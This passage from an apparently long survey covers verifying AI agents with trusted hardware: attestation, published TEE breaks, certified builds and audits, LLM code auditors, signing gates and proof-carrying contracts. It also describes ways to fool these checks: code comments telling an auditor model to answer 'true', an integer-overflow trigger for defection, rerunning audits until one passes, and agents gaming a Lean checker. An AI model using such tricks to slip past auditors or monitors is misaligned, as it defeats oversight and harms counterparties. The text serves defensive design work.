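The test set-up had two further gaps. Llama Guard ran on an outside service, so the attestation showed that the wrapper had sent the text there but not which model had checked it. A proof of inference could fill that gap. The chatbot version also left the input x out of the hash, so a developer could present an old "yes" as the answer to a new question unless the user checked when the TEE had signed it.

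The same design suits the short rule from the section on zero-knowledge proofs. B's principal could publish a wrapper containing the rule "If V(m) = 1, cooperate; otherwise defect" and load its private model and prices as secret data. A would read the rule in the published wrapper and use the measurement to check that this wrapper is running. Clever wording can't get past this rule, as it can with a guardrail based on judging language. The attestation would take about a tenth of a second. A would still need to know that the wrapper's decision is the one that takes effect, and that the hardware's report is true.

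### Keys, firmware and locked doors

Anyone who can sign with the manufacturer's root key can produce a valid report for a TEE that doesn't exist. Allen and colleagues point out that nothing in the design stops a manufacturer and a spy agency from doing this together. They wouldn't necessarily be able to read a TEE that was already running, but they could add a fake participant that everyone else would accept. Two companies negotiating a price can probably ignore this risk, but neither country in the territorial dispute would accept a report on the other's army from a chip made by the other's industry.

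The verifier also relies on firmware, the manufacturer's software inside the chip, and firmware has bugs. According to SecurityWeek's *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (2026), Intel and AMD published fixes for more than 80 vulnerabilities in their products in February 2026. One of them, which Intel and Google found together in TDX, could lead to full compromise. Because of such bugs, the report includes the firmware version, and A may have to refuse a version it previously accepted.

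Restricting physical access is the most awkward requirement. Allen and colleagues explain that current server TEEs mainly defend against attacks by software. To protect terabytes of memory with little delay, manufacturers gave up some of the physical protection that the original SGX had, and they rely on the cloud company to keep intruders away from the machines.

That arrangement suits a hospital that rents a protected machine, since the cloud company's staff would gain little from its records and could lose a lot. It suits two agents less well, because B's principal would gain the most from a false report about B's agent and can open the machine at any time if the agent runs on B's own premises. A should therefore insist that the agent run in the data centre of a company with no stake in the deal. An ordinary attestation doesn't show where the machine is, but Allen and colleagues cite recent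 work that links the attestation to evidence that the host is a registered machine in a secured data centre.

The machine's owner can also switch the TEE off and restart it from an older saved state, without breaking anything. Xie and colleagues list this as something a program in a TEE must defend against. B's principal could let its agent hear A's best offer, then restore the earlier copy and bargain again with better instructions.

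### Published breaks in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have broken every major server TEE in the past fifteen months. In autumn 2025, two teams used physical access to defeat Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV on servers with an older type of memory. The Hacker News (2025) reported that WireTap, one of the attacks, mainly exposed secret data and required about $1,000 of equipment. The other, Battering RAM, mainly let the attacker tamper with data and required equipment that cost less than $50.

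A third attack, TEE.fail, extended the problem to current servers with Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP. SecurityWeek put the equipment at under $1,000. TEE.fail also broke Nvidia's GPU attestation, which relies on a protected virtual machine on the processor. Intel and AMD replied that physical attacks are outside what these products promise to prevent. Intel kept that position in its own *TEE.fail* (2025), and AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no fix. AMD did offer updates against a different physical attack as an extra precaution in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, while still calling that attack out of scope.

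DDRop, disclosed in September 2026, is more serious for agents. It affects Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP and the server version of SGX. The attack required $159 of parts, control of the server's software and one brief visit to the machine (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, *DDRop*, 2026). On TDX, the researchers could read another customer's protected memory and make a malicious virtual machine produce a valid report with a trusted program's measurement. Intel offers a stricter memory setting that prevents the memory reading but not the false report. Earlier attacks on up-to-date TDX systems had only read data, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026).

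Other attacks don't require physical access to the server. In April 2026, Tom's Hardware described Fabricked, an attack that a dishonest host could use to read protected memory on AMD servers and forge attestation reports. AMD responded with a schedule of fixes in *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration*. In November, some of the same researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed a separate flaw with similar results. Their attack, *Mior* (2026), requires control of the server's hypervisor and start-up firmware, which the machine's owner already has. In tests on one recent AMD chip, it read and altered protected memory in all 1,000 attempts.

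SEV-SNP is supposed to withstand a machine's dishonest owner, so AMD can't dismiss the Mior attack as out of scope. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that AMD's first firmware fix is dated 12 August and that server makers were due to get a further update in December. Machines without these updates remain exposed. The report also describes Skyfall, an attack that let a dishonest host recover secrets such as a disk-encryption key from AMD's protected machines.

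Intel's TDX also leaks data. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) responds to research in which a dishonest host inferred sensitive data by watching how a protected machine used shared parts of the processor. Intel answered that software inside the TEE can prevent this by following Intel's programming guidelines.

These attacks harm different people. Leaked memory hurts B's principal if it rents a machine from somebody else, because the host might learn B's price ceiling. A forged measurement hurts A, and B's principal may be the forger. A should therefore compare the value of the deal with the cost of a forgery. Hardly anyone would tamper with a server for a few pounds, but needing $159 of parts and a few minutes alone with the machine would not deter a forger when a million pounds is at stake. For a deal that large, A should want either a neutral data centre or a cryptographic proof that doesn't depend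 on the chip.

### The measurement of a secret program

Even on perfect hardware, a measurement is useful only to someone who knows what it stands for. Suppose B keeps its whole agent secret, including the rule that decides whether to cooperate, and its TEE reports the measurement 90 from the earlier example. A has no source code to build, so it has nothing to compare the number with. A can't tell from the hash alone whether the program cooperates with cooperators or waits for a large enough deal and then defects, because either program's hash would look random.

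A can learn that B is running the same program as yesterday. This is somewhat useful if B's agent has a good record under that program's hash, or if an evaluator has tested it. But any change to the program, even a bug fix, changes the hash, so the record starts over.

In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) make a similar point about the certificates that companies issue to attested programs. Such a certificate "authenticates the container and not the content", and doesn't guarantee what the program will do next. Proof-of-Guardrail avoids this problem by publishing the code that A needs to check. A principal that wants to keep that code secret needs a person or program that A trusts to read it, perhaps inside a separate TEE.

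## Audits inside trusted hardware: certifying code the verifier cannot read

Suppose B's principal keeps the whole agent secret, and A wants to know whether B cooperates with cooperators. Allen and colleagues point out that neither attestation nor a zero-knowledge proof is enough here. Attestation identifies the program B is running but doesn't show what it does, while a zero-knowledge proof can show what some hidden program does but not that B is running it. A zero-knowledge proof also needs the property stated as an exact formula, which is hard to write for "contains no backdoor" or "handles customers' data properly".

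*πCreds* (Breckenridge, Fábrega and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting a language model read the code inside a TEE. B's principal sends in the code, and only a verdict and the code's hash come out. If B's live agent later attests to the same hash, the verdict applies to it. One example in the paper is a bill-payment service whose customers want to know that it deletes card numbers after each payment, but whose owner doesn't want to publish the source code.

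### Two certificates and a live attestation

Comparing hashes directly works only if the audited file is also the file that runs. Auditors usually read source code, but the machine runs a compiled program with a different hash. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) connects the two with a pair of certificates, each signed by a TEE's hardware. It treats B's developer as the adversary, who may present forged, outdated or mismatched certificates.

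Here is the procedure with made-up four-character hashes:

1. B's principal sends its source code to a public program, the builder, which runs in a TEE. The builder hashes the source (8f3a) and the build settings (22d0), compiles the code and measures the result (5b91). The hardware signs a build certificate containing all three values.
2. The principal sends the same source and settings to another public program, the auditor, also in a TEE. The auditor hashes them again and runs a list of checks. The hardware signs an audit certificate containing 8f3a, 22d0, the list of checks and the verdict.
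3. The principal starts the compiled program and gives A both certificates.
4. A asks the running agent for an ordinary attestation, which reports the measurement 5b91.

A can now trace the verdict to the agent:

> running agent 5b91 → build certificate: 5b91 comes from source 8f3a → audit certificate: source 8f3a passed

A never sees the source, the settings or the compiled program. If B's principal swaps anything along the way, two values that should match will differ:

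| What B's principal does | What A finds |
|---|---|
| Runs a different program | The live attestation reports c07e instead of 5b91 |
| Has one source audited and compiles another | The audit certificate contains 8f3a, the build certificate d415 |
| Compiles the audited source with a hidden option switched on | The settings hashes are 22d0 and 91ae |
| Rewrites the auditor so that everything passes | The auditor's measurement isn't the one A expects |
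| Changes "fail" to "pass" in a genuine certificate | The text no longer matches the hash that the hardware signed |

A must compute the expected measurement from published code to catch a rewritten auditor, so the builder and the auditor have to be public even though the agent is secret. Their compilers matter too, because a malicious compiler can add a backdoor to a program whose source is clean. *Kettle* (2026) describes a builder designed with this in mind. Every release of the builder is a reproducible build, so outsiders can check it byte for byte.

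Allen and colleagues write that the principal can publish the code's hash because it leaks nothing about the code. This is true only if nobody can guess the code, as with any hash. If B's agent is a well-known template with a secret price filled in, its principal should add to the source code a comment containing a long random number.

### Compiling in a TEE

The builder comes from an earlier paper by Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues (2025). *Attestable Builds* addresses attacks like the one on the software company SolarWinds in 2020, when intruders on its build server added code to updates without touching the source. Reproducible builds can expose such tampering, but only if outsiders have the source and compile it themselves. Making builds reproducible also takes a lot of work. The Debian project, which maintains a version of Linux, needed twelve years to produce its first fully reproducible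 image.

Compiling runs scripts that come with the source, and a malicious author could write one to alter the builder's records. Hugenroth and colleagues' builder therefore stores the source hash before any script starts, prevents later changes to it, and runs the scripts in a sandbox, a closed-off area within the TEE.

On Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, starting the builder took about 42 seconds. Compiling eleven pieces of open-source software then took 1 hour 34 minutes, compared with 1 hour 22 minutes on an ordinary server. A stricter sandbox raised the time to 2 hours 14 minutes. The largest project, the Clang compiler, took 63 minutes, or 79 with the stricter sandbox, compared with 54 on the ordinary server. Most agents are much smaller than a compiler, so the delay should not deter anyone. *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026) proposes using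 cryptography instead of trusted hardware to establish the same link between source and program. Imamura considers zero-knowledge proofs impractical for work as heavy as a full software build, because the time to prove a computation grows with its size.

B's principal needs the certificates only once for each version of its agent and can show them to every counterparty. But people can also go on trusting a forged certificate long after the forger has left the machine. Imamura recommends running the builder and auditor at a neutral cloud company because current chips are vulnerable to cheap physical attacks. If the chip's manufacturer withdraws a faulty firmware version, B's principal has to obtain new certificates. If the build isn't reproducible, the new program may have a different measurement, in which case the principal must also replace the running agent.

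### What the auditor can check

Imamura's design accepts any automated audit, so the meaning of a "pass" depends on which one the auditor ran. A fuzzer runs a program on many generated inputs and checks for failures, so a pass means only that none of those inputs caused one. Static analysis examines code without running it. For example, taint analysis tracks whether secret data can reach an output. A pass from a proof checker is the strongest, because a correct formal proof covers every possible input.

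B's principal can give the auditor the proof as a secret input along with the code. For the conditional-cooperation rule, the auditor would check an ordinary proof at normal speed, and A would learn that the hidden program meets the public specification. The zero-knowledge systems described earlier achieve the same result without requiring trust in a chip's manufacturer, but they can take minutes on examples that a normal proof checker might handle almost instantly.

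Imamura has built only part of this. The prototype runs in Intel's SGX. It checks the syntax of a single Python script, scans the script with Bandit, a tool that looks for common security mistakes, and issues an audit certificate. Imamura reports no running times. A complete version would also have to cover libraries that the agent loads while it runs, since somebody could replace one without changing the agent's measurement.

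### Putting yes-or-no questions to a language model

A fixed list of checks can't answer every question A might have. Rowstron (2026), in *Agentic Witnessing*, lets the verifier choose the questions and has a language model look for the answers. With A as the verifier and B's principal as the owner of the code, it works like this:

1. B's principal hashes every file in its repository (the folder that holds the project's code) and signs the list of hashes.
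2. It starts a public auditor program in a TEE and sets limits, such as 40 questions in total and 50 requests for files or searches per question.
3. A checks the auditor's attestation and sends a question. A's own language model can break a broad question into narrower ones that have yes-or-no answers.
4. The auditor's language model lists, searches and reads B's files. If a file doesn't match the signed list, the audit stops.
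5. A simple filter lets only four answers out: "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". A gets no explanation.
6. B's computer and the auditor each keep a running hash of their exchanges, where new hash = H(old hash ‖ request ‖ reply). B's principal must sign the latest hash before A receives a certified answer.

At the end, the auditor encrypts a full log of its reasoning so that only B's principal can read it. The principal can produce the log later, for example in court.

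Rowstron tested the system on 21 public repositories that accompany computer science papers, treating the code as if it were private. The audits used Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview and took between 20 and 85 minutes each. The auditor found that the code fully implemented the paper in 18 cases, partly in two and not at all in one. Rowstron checked the unexpected answers by hand and judged them correct. When he gave the verifier a randomly chosen wrong paper, the system answered "no" for all 21 repositories. This was an easy test, because a random paper usually describes a different program. In a harder case, an early draft of Rowstron's own paper described limits on the number of questions that he hadn't yet programmed, and the auditor detected that they were missing.

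Other results were less consistent. Three of the five questions concerned only the code: whether it was complete and tested, how polished it was, and whether its cryptography was correct. Swapping the paper shouldn't affect these answers, but 18 of the 63 changed. For five repositories, the verdict on the cryptography changed between "yes" and "no". Rowstron thinks these were mostly borderline cases. Even so, A would not want to rely heavily on an answer that a second run might reverse.

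Rowstron gave the same tasks to Gemini CLI, a coding tool with full access to the files. It disagreed with 11 of the auditor's 105 answers. In one repository, the auditor had accepted the code as complete and tested, but Gemini CLI found source files that were empty shells. The tool agreed with all the answers about whether the code matched the paper. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the tool could see the auditor's verdicts and ran on the same kind of model.

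Rowstron's experiment only simulated the TEE, and its language model ran on Google's servers, so Google could have read the supposedly private code. Running the model on a protected GPU would prevent this. Breckenridge and colleagues already run their auditor's model on one, an Nvidia H100. In a small demonstration, their auditor found a password-like key written into a web server's code and a flaw that would let attackers tamper with the server's database. For A's purposes, Rowstron's system would also need a build certificate, because B's principal could otherwise show the auditor a clean repository and run different code.

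### Why 40 answers reveal at most 80 bits

Each answer takes one of four values, so it can carry at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits, and A can learn at most 80 bits from the forty answers in a session. This limit holds even if A tricks the auditor into using the four answers as a code for something else, as long as the filter works and A learns nothing from other signs, such as how long an answer takes. Rowstron suggests that the auditor could always wait a fixed time, say 20 minutes, before replying, but hasn't implemented this.

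Eighty bits is very little compared with a file of weights, and it isn't enough to recover a 256-bit cryptographic key, because 176 bits would remain unknown. But four sessions could reveal up to 320 bits, so the limit has to apply to all of A's sessions together. The longest audit in the tests used 54 questions, which could reveal up to 108 bits.

The limit does little to protect a short secret. A can discover a threat threshold with 20 yes-or-no questions, well within the limit, or with only ten if it can use all four possible answers. B's principal would have to reject such questions before the auditor answers them, which Rowstron mentions as a simple extension.

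A could also try to smuggle information out through an ordinary-looking verdict. Breckenridge and colleagues give the example of a verifier who fine-tunes the auditor's model, which rates how much someone knows about a product from their purchase history. The verifier trains it to give men even scores and women odd ones. This changes each score by at most one point, so every rating still looks reasonable. In the same way, A could train a model to give even safety scores to agents that give in to threats. In the paper's tests, strict limits on the output greatly weakened such attacks. B's principal can protect itself further by insisting on a model that A had no part in training.

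### Certified test scores for hidden weights

When the secret is a file of weights, no compiling is necessary. In *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), the model's owner sends encrypted weights to a TEE, and an outside evaluator sends an encrypted test to the same TEE. Neither sees the other's files, so the owner can't train the model on the questions. The hardware signs the score together with hashes of the weights and the test, and the TEE publishes the result in a public log. Later, another TEE loads the weights, checks their hash against the log and answers users. Each reply comes with an attestation that links the prompt, the reply, the weights and the score.

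Schnabl and colleagues tried this with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, compressed to 4 bits per weight to fit into a Nitro enclave. It answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on a GPU. The TEE itself probably didn't cause the drop, since the compressed model scored 52.6% and 48.6% in two runs outside it. An owner may want to certify the compressed model and then serve the original, so A should insist on a score for the version it will deal with.

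The enclave had no GPU, so the model produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on a GPU. The price was $5.80 per 100,000 tokens instead of $0.12, about 48 times as much. The paper's introduction gives a figure of 21.7 times, which matches the price on the same kind of processor without a TEE. Testing B's model on 300 scenarios of 500 tokens each would take A nearly a day and cost about $9. Schnabl and colleagues thought protected GPUs could bring the extra cost down to about five times. Slowdowns measured on protected GPUs since then suggest it could now be far lower.

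Like any other test score, a certified one can't rule out a hidden backdoor.

### Code written to pass

Allen and colleagues list as an open question how reliably a language model can judge code whose author is trying to deceive it. Unless the agent can load more code later, the certificates at least force B's principal to put any betrayal in the source that the auditor reads, so the principal has to disguise it.

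Suppose the agent stores the value of a deal in pence as a signed 32-bit integer, which can't go above 2,147,483,647. The value of a £25 million deal wraps around to a negative number. Another line makes the agent defect if the value is negative, which looks sensible because no deal should have a negative value. The agent then cooperates on every deal up to about £21.5 million and defects on the £25 million one. An auditor could easily miss this, and if someone noticed, the principal could call it a mistake.

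B's principal could also address instructions to the auditor, for example in a code comment telling the language model to ignore errors and answer "true". Rowstron accepts that the auditor can't avoid reading such text, because it has to read the files to audit them.

The coding agents that checked Xie and colleagues' relay found most or all of the planted violations, which is some evidence that language models make good auditors. But finding planted faults in a short program is easier than finding one well-disguised line in a large one, and Rowstron's auditor made mistakes even on code that nobody had written to deceive it. Breckenridge and colleagues tested deliberate deception, though with purchase histories instead of code. Someone who wanted to look like an expert had to buy real products, and a modest budget still shifted the model's score noticeably. B's principal has more freedom,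 because it can write whatever code it likes with almost no expense.

Because the auditor is public, B's principal can also test one disguise after another in private. Even without a better disguise, it can rerun the audit until a bad program passes. If the auditor wrongly passes a bad program one time in ten, 20 independent runs give an 88% chance of at least one pass, and the principal can throw the other certificates away. Imamura warns that a certificate shows the result of only one audit, so the program may have failed others. He recommends that verifiers decide in advance which audits they require. Even better, A could start the audit itself and choose the questions after B's principal has signed the list of file hashes, as Rowstron's protocol allows.

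Rowstron's main defence against hidden instructions is the record they leave. The principal has to put them in the files before the audit starts and then sign a hash that covers everything the auditor read. A can also have the auditor search for such instructions. If B's computer hides a file from the search and the auditor later opens it, the auditor can detect the omission and stop. The record may deter a company that expects to end up in court. It is less useful against a principal that plans to cheat once and disappear, especially since only the principal can decrypt the detailed log.

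Combining different kinds of audit should help more, because they fail in different ways. A fuzzer that tries very large deals would probably expose the £25 million trick. A proof checker would certainly expose it if the specification covers deals of every size, because there is no valid proof that the agent always cooperates with cooperators. A comment in the code also can't make a proof checker accept a bad proof. The rule that decides whether to cooperate can be short enough for a formal proof, so A should demand one for that rule and use a language model for questions that nobody can state formally, such as whether the agent handles A's data properly.

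## Giving the proven program control of the action

Even if B's certificates are genuine and A knows that B's running program cooperates with cooperators, B's principal can still ignore the program's output and send a different order from another computer.

Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025), in *VET Your Agent*, treat the agent's host, whoever controls the machine it runs on, as the main adversary. A host can override its agent, impersonate it, hold back its messages, or run it many times and show only the result it prefers. They cite developers who impersonated their own agents for profit, and others who allegedly manipulated an agent's output to advertise crypto tokens or approve salary payments. On four of the seven "autonomous agent" platforms they compared, the operator controls execution. Their system attaches to each output a proof that it came from the declared agent. They describe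 this as only a first step towards autonomy, because the host can still suppress any output.

### When an honest report is enough

These tricks matter only if the principal gains by using them. Take the prisoner's dilemma from the first section and lower the payoff for defecting against a cooperator from 5 to 2:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A defects** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

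The game is now a stag hunt, in which R > T > P > S. If A is sure that B will cooperate, A does best by cooperating too. But A may still defect for fear that B will, since A gets 0 if it cooperates alone. If A thinks B will cooperate with probability p, cooperating earns A 3p on average and defecting earns 2p + (1 − p), so A should cooperate only if p is above one half.

In *Lean-Verified Handshake*, Ondras uses Lean to prove a theorem about games with this order of payoffs, where every agent goes through a shared wrapper and attests either "cooperate" or "defect". Attesting "cooperate" never earns an agent less than attesting "defect", and sometimes earns it more. Universal cooperation is the only equilibrium in which no agent can be made better off without making another worse off. The result covers two agents with different payoffs as well as larger groups.

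*Axiom-Audited Trustworthy Formalization of Game-Theoretic Commitment in Lean*, a companion paper, reports that all 56 parts of the formal development rest only on Lean's standard axioms. It also isolates the one outside assumption, that an agent's attestation faithfully reflects its intent. Ondras only sketches how a TEE might provide such attestations.

The theorem doesn't cover the prisoner's dilemma, where T is greater than R. In a stag hunt, a principal that learns the other side will cooperate has no reason to override its own agent, but in the prisoner's dilemma it can earn 5 instead of 3 by doing so. An honest report of the agent's intent is therefore not enough, and the proven program must also control the move.

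Suppose a wrapper makes both agents' moves, playing "cooperate" for both if both attest "cooperate" and "defect" for both otherwise. In the prisoner's dilemma, attesting "cooperate" then earns 3 if the other agent does the same and 1 if it doesn't, while attesting "defect" always earns 1. Cooperation is again the better choice, but only because neither principal can make its own move. *Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, another formalisation in Lean, finds many cooperative equilibria in the prisoner's dilemma among nine programs that search for proofs about each other's code. In that setting, a program's output is its move.

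### Keys, deposits and expiry dates

B's principal can get around a proven program in four main ways:

| Escape | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Override | An employee logs in and sends "defect" | Only the attested program holds the signing key |
| Update | The principal replaces the program after A has checked it | A fresh attestation with each action, and an expiry date |
| Second agent | A copy without the rule uses the same money or data | Only the first agent can reach the money or data |
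| Another account | A subsidiary does what the agent promised not to do | A deposit that the principal loses if A proves a breach |

To prevent an override, the program creates its signing key inside the TEE, so the principal never has a copy. Whoever carries out the action must accept only orders signed with that key. *Secure Autonomous Agent Payments* (2025) puts this check in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that can hold money. The contract can require an attestation with each transaction or accept only keys from a list of approved TEEs. With an ordinary bank account, B's principal would also have to give up the account password and the right to reset it. A would need the bank to confirm this, because B's attestation covers only B's machine.

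*Agent Authenticator* (2026) defines levels that let a service tell how well an agent's key is protected. At AL3, the key is kept in a TEE that also isolates the agent's code. At AL1, it may be kept in a keystore without hardware isolation. An AL1 key may be safe enough from outside thieves, but A is worried about B's own principal, so A should insist on AL3.

A fresh attestation deals with updates. In *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025), the user sends a policy and a random number with each request, and receives a signed report covering the model, its data, the policies, the input, the result and that number. If a promise is about the future, giving it an expiry date lets B's principal upgrade the agent afterwards without breaking the promise. B's principal can still switch the machine off before that date, so A should treat silence as defection.

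Second agents are harder to deal with. *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the problem that a key doesn't identify who is operating an agent or which code it is running. Its scheme registers a cryptographic commitment to the agent's code on a blockchain and links it to an owner whose identity an approved institution has checked. The agent then proves in zero knowledge that it is running the registered code and that the owner authorised it. In the paper's example, a shopping agent and a merchant's agent identify each other this way before a laptop sale. If something goes wrong, the injured party knows whom to hold responsible. But B's principal could leave its second agent unregistered. It is safer to give the first agent sole control of whatever the deal is about, so that the second has no power over it.

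That isn't possible if B's principal could break the promise with money or goods it already holds elsewhere. A deposit can deter this. B gains 2 points by defecting against a cooperator in the prisoner's dilemma, so if A can prove a breach with probability p, a deposit of D deters B when pD > 2. The deposit must exceed 2 if A can always prove the breach and 20 if A can prove one in ten, and no deposit is large enough if A can never prove it.

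### A small rule in front of a large model

Few principals would give a language model sole control of their bank account, so the practical design divides the agent in two. The large private model proposes actions. A small fixed program, the gate, holds the only signing keys and signs the actions that satisfy a rule.

The gate must hold the signing keys as well as enforce the rule. If it only approved proposals and left the signing to the model, the principal could have the model sign actions the gate had rejected. The gate must also sign the same action it checked, or someone could change the amount between the check and the signature. The wrapper that Jin and colleagues built around a private agent has a similar structure, though it filters and attests to messages instead of controlling an account.

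*Agent Authenticator* treats the model and everything it starts as untrusted. A separate program holds the keys, enforces the user's limits and produces the signatures. The software that launched the agent reads the website's address from the live connection, so a model deceived by a fake bank site can't get a signature that works at the real one. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (2026) adds a defence against malicious text. It fixes the user's exact instruction before the agent reads anything from outside, and the agent can't change it afterwards. Each conversation also has its own short session, so nobody can reuse a request from one conversation in another.

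B's principal can replace the model every week without changing the gate's measurement, so the certificates stay valid.

A gate that only approves or rejects proposals is better at preventing actions than at ensuring they happen. It can stop every payment above £10,000, but it can't deliver goods if the model never proposes a delivery. For conditional cooperation, the gate therefore has to choose the action itself, as the short rule described earlier does.

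### Proof-Carrying Contracts

Some rules are too complicated for a small gate to apply. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026), the agent must attach to each action a formal proof that the action complies with the contract. The gate, called the Airlock, only checks the proof.

In their example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to book three hotel nights and obtain a visa. The agency's agent may spend at most €2,000, may book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10, and may send the passport only to the consulate. A language model with an agreed prompt supplies the ratings. The Airlock holds the passport and the agency's €300 fee. Both sides use remote attestation to check the Airlock before they sign the contract. The agency's agent then runs inside the Airlock, where it can act only through the contract's tools.

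An imagined session shows how this works:

1. The agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency commission. The hotel has no rating, so no valid proof exists and the Airlock rejects the booking.
2. The agent requests a rating and gets a 5. It asks again and gets the same recorded 5.
3. It finds a hotel rated 8 and books a night for €900.
4. An email that claims to be from the visa office asks for the passport. The agent tries to send it, and the Airlock rejects the request because the address isn't the consulate's. It doesn't need to recognise the fraud.
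5. The agent claims its fee too early and fails. Once it has the visa and all three nights, its proof succeeds and the Airlock pays the €300. The family can't block the payment.

If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the family gets the €300 back.

Write D(i, s, s′) if action i, starting from situation s, could lead to situation s′, and C(s′) if s′ complies with the contract. The agent has to prove:

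∀s′: D(i, s, s′) ⇒ C(s′)

It must prove this for every situation s consistent with the information it has, and show that the tool's description covers the action. Possible extra fees therefore count against the budget. If the agent has already reserved €900, the condition for a further payment of up to q euros is 900 + q ≤ 2,000. The Airlock records the full q before it sends the payment instruction, so a late charge can't push the total over the limit.

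A fixed rule of at most €600 a night would also protect the budget, but it would reject nights at €900, €500 and €500, which cost only €1,900 in total. With proofs, the agent can use any plan that keeps the contract. Because the situation may change while the agent looks for a proof, the proof must also allow for a stated number of the Airlock's routine checks, after which the proof expires.

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that no agent can break the contract, however malicious it is, under seven assumptions:

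- The proof checker accepts only true statements.
- The descriptions of the tools cover everything the tools can do.
- The Airlock's automatic steps keep the contract.
- The Airlock runs as designed.
- Its records match the world.
- The formal terms capture the protection that the parties want.
- The agent can't act except through the Airlock.

None of these assumptions requires the agent to be honest, but several depend on outsiders. The payment company has to refuse charges above the limit, and the hotel has to honour its confirmation. The last assumption rules out an override. If the agency's agent also had the payment password, it could spend the money directly and the theorem would no longer apply.

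The Airlock also has to write the statement that the agent must prove. Ciliberto and colleagues cite a case in which agents cheated a Lean submission system by changing its notation, which can make a hard statement trivial.

The paper contains machine-checked proofs but no experiments, so it is unclear how often real agents could find the proofs in time. Ciliberto and colleagues want future tests to count completed tasks as well as violations, because a gate that rejects everything would never break a contract. The theory also covers only one agent under one contract. Two agents that bind each other need a gate on each side.

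### Two purchasing agents share their prices

Suppose A and B buy steel for two manufacturers, and each has a list of 400 prices it has paid. Both could bargain better if they knew what the other pays, but each worries that the other will sell its list. They agree on this rule for their gates:

> 1. Send our prices only to a gate certified for this same rule.
> 2. Keep the other side's prices inside the gate, and delete them on 31 December.
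> 3. When a supplier signs a quote, tell our model whether it is above the other side's median price. Do this at most ten times.
> 4. Sign the model's reply to the supplier, which must be "accept" or "reject".
> 5. Send nothing else except messages needed to run this exchange with the other side's gate.

The exchange might go as follows, with made-up four-character hashes. Steps 2 to 4 show only A's checks on B, but B makes the same checks on A.

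1. Both principals hash the text of the rule and get e71c.
2. B's principal writes its gate and obtains the two certificates described in the previous section. The build certificate links the measurement 64da to the source code b20f. The audit certificate records that a proof checker accepted a proof that b20f follows rule e71c.
3. A's gate sends the fresh number 5518. B's chip signs a report containing 64da, 5518 and two public keys that B's gate has created, one for encryption and one for signatures.
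4. A's gate checks the report and both certificates. It follows the chain from 64da to b20f to e71c, and confirms that e71c is the hash of its own rule.
5. A's gate encrypts 20 prices so that only B's gate can read them. B's gate sends 20 in return, and they continue until each has all 400. If either side stops early, the other has sent at most 20 prices more than it received, and those are still subject to the rule.
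6. A supplier offers B steel at £870 a tonne and signs the quote. B's gate mixes the quote with a random value, hashes it, and sends the hash to A's gate with a fresh attestation. A's gate adds one to its count of B's questions and signs a permission for that hash.
7. A's median is £840, so B's gate tells its model "above". The model chooses "reject", and the gate signs the reply and sends it to the supplier.

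Under step 6, B's principal cannot get extra answers by restoring an earlier copy of its gate, because A's gate keeps the count and an old permission works only for the old quote. The audit certificate also covers the signed reply in step 7 because, as Allen and colleagues point out, an audit tied to a program's hash extends to any output that the program attests to.

| | Learns | Doesn't learn |
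|---|---|---|
| Each principal | That the other gate follows the rule, how many questions it has asked, and up to ten answers about the other side's median | The other side's 400 prices, its gate's source code, its model and its quotes |
| The supplier | That B rejected the quote | A's prices, or B's reason |
| The auditor's host | That the gate passed | The gate's source code |

This arrangement is much stronger than a promise not to sell the list. B's principal can override its model or start a second agent, but neither has the key to A's prices. If the principal changes B's gate, the measurement changes and A's gate refuses further permissions. The principal can't sell the list through a subsidiary either, because it never has the list.

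The ten answers are a weak point because a friendly supplier could sign fake quotes to help B search for the median, and ten yes-or-no answers can pick out one price among 1,024. A should assume that B's principal might learn the median and sell that. With only three answers, B could narrow the median only to one of eight ranges. The proofs also don't show that either list is genuine, though supplier-signed invoices would help. Anyone who breaks into the TEE can read all 400 prices, so a valuable list belongs in a neutral data centre.

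### Binding threats

Carrying out a threat usually hurts the threatener too, so the victim has reason to doubt it. An extortionist can remove that doubt by handing the threat to a program it can't stop. Ciliberto and colleagues raise this problem about their own system, citing Hammond and colleagues (2025), and add that binding agreements can help parties coordinate in ways that harm outsiders. The two purchasing agents, for example, could use similar gates to enforce a secret limit on what they pay suppliers.

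Research on smart contracts shows how much power this can give. *Game theory on the blockchain* (2021) proves that giving one player a smart contract is equivalent to making it the Stackelberg leader, the player who commits to a strategy first and leaves the others to respond. A contract that depends on other players' contracts can be even more powerful. In *Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments* (2024), several vendors offer the same popsicle to one buyer. Competition would normally keep the price down, but the first vendor can commit to undercutting any rival that doesn't agree to charge more than it does. The rivals sell nothing either way, so they lose nothing by agreeing, and the first vendor can charge the most the buyer would pay. This strategy is conditional in the same way as conditional cooperation, but it raises the price for the buyer.

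The details of a contract can weaken a threat. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (2023) analyses online sales with deposits. In one design, a seller could threaten not to send the goods and so push the buyer into making a false complaint, which would cost the buyer its deposit. In another, the seller no longer gains from this threat because an arbiter that sometimes makes mistakes might accept the false complaint and punish the seller.

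Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that some contracts should require extra approval or disclosure before an Airlock will enforce them, and that Airlocks could restrict which tools and resources they offer. They leave open who should decide. These limits would not stop an extortionist that builds its own device.

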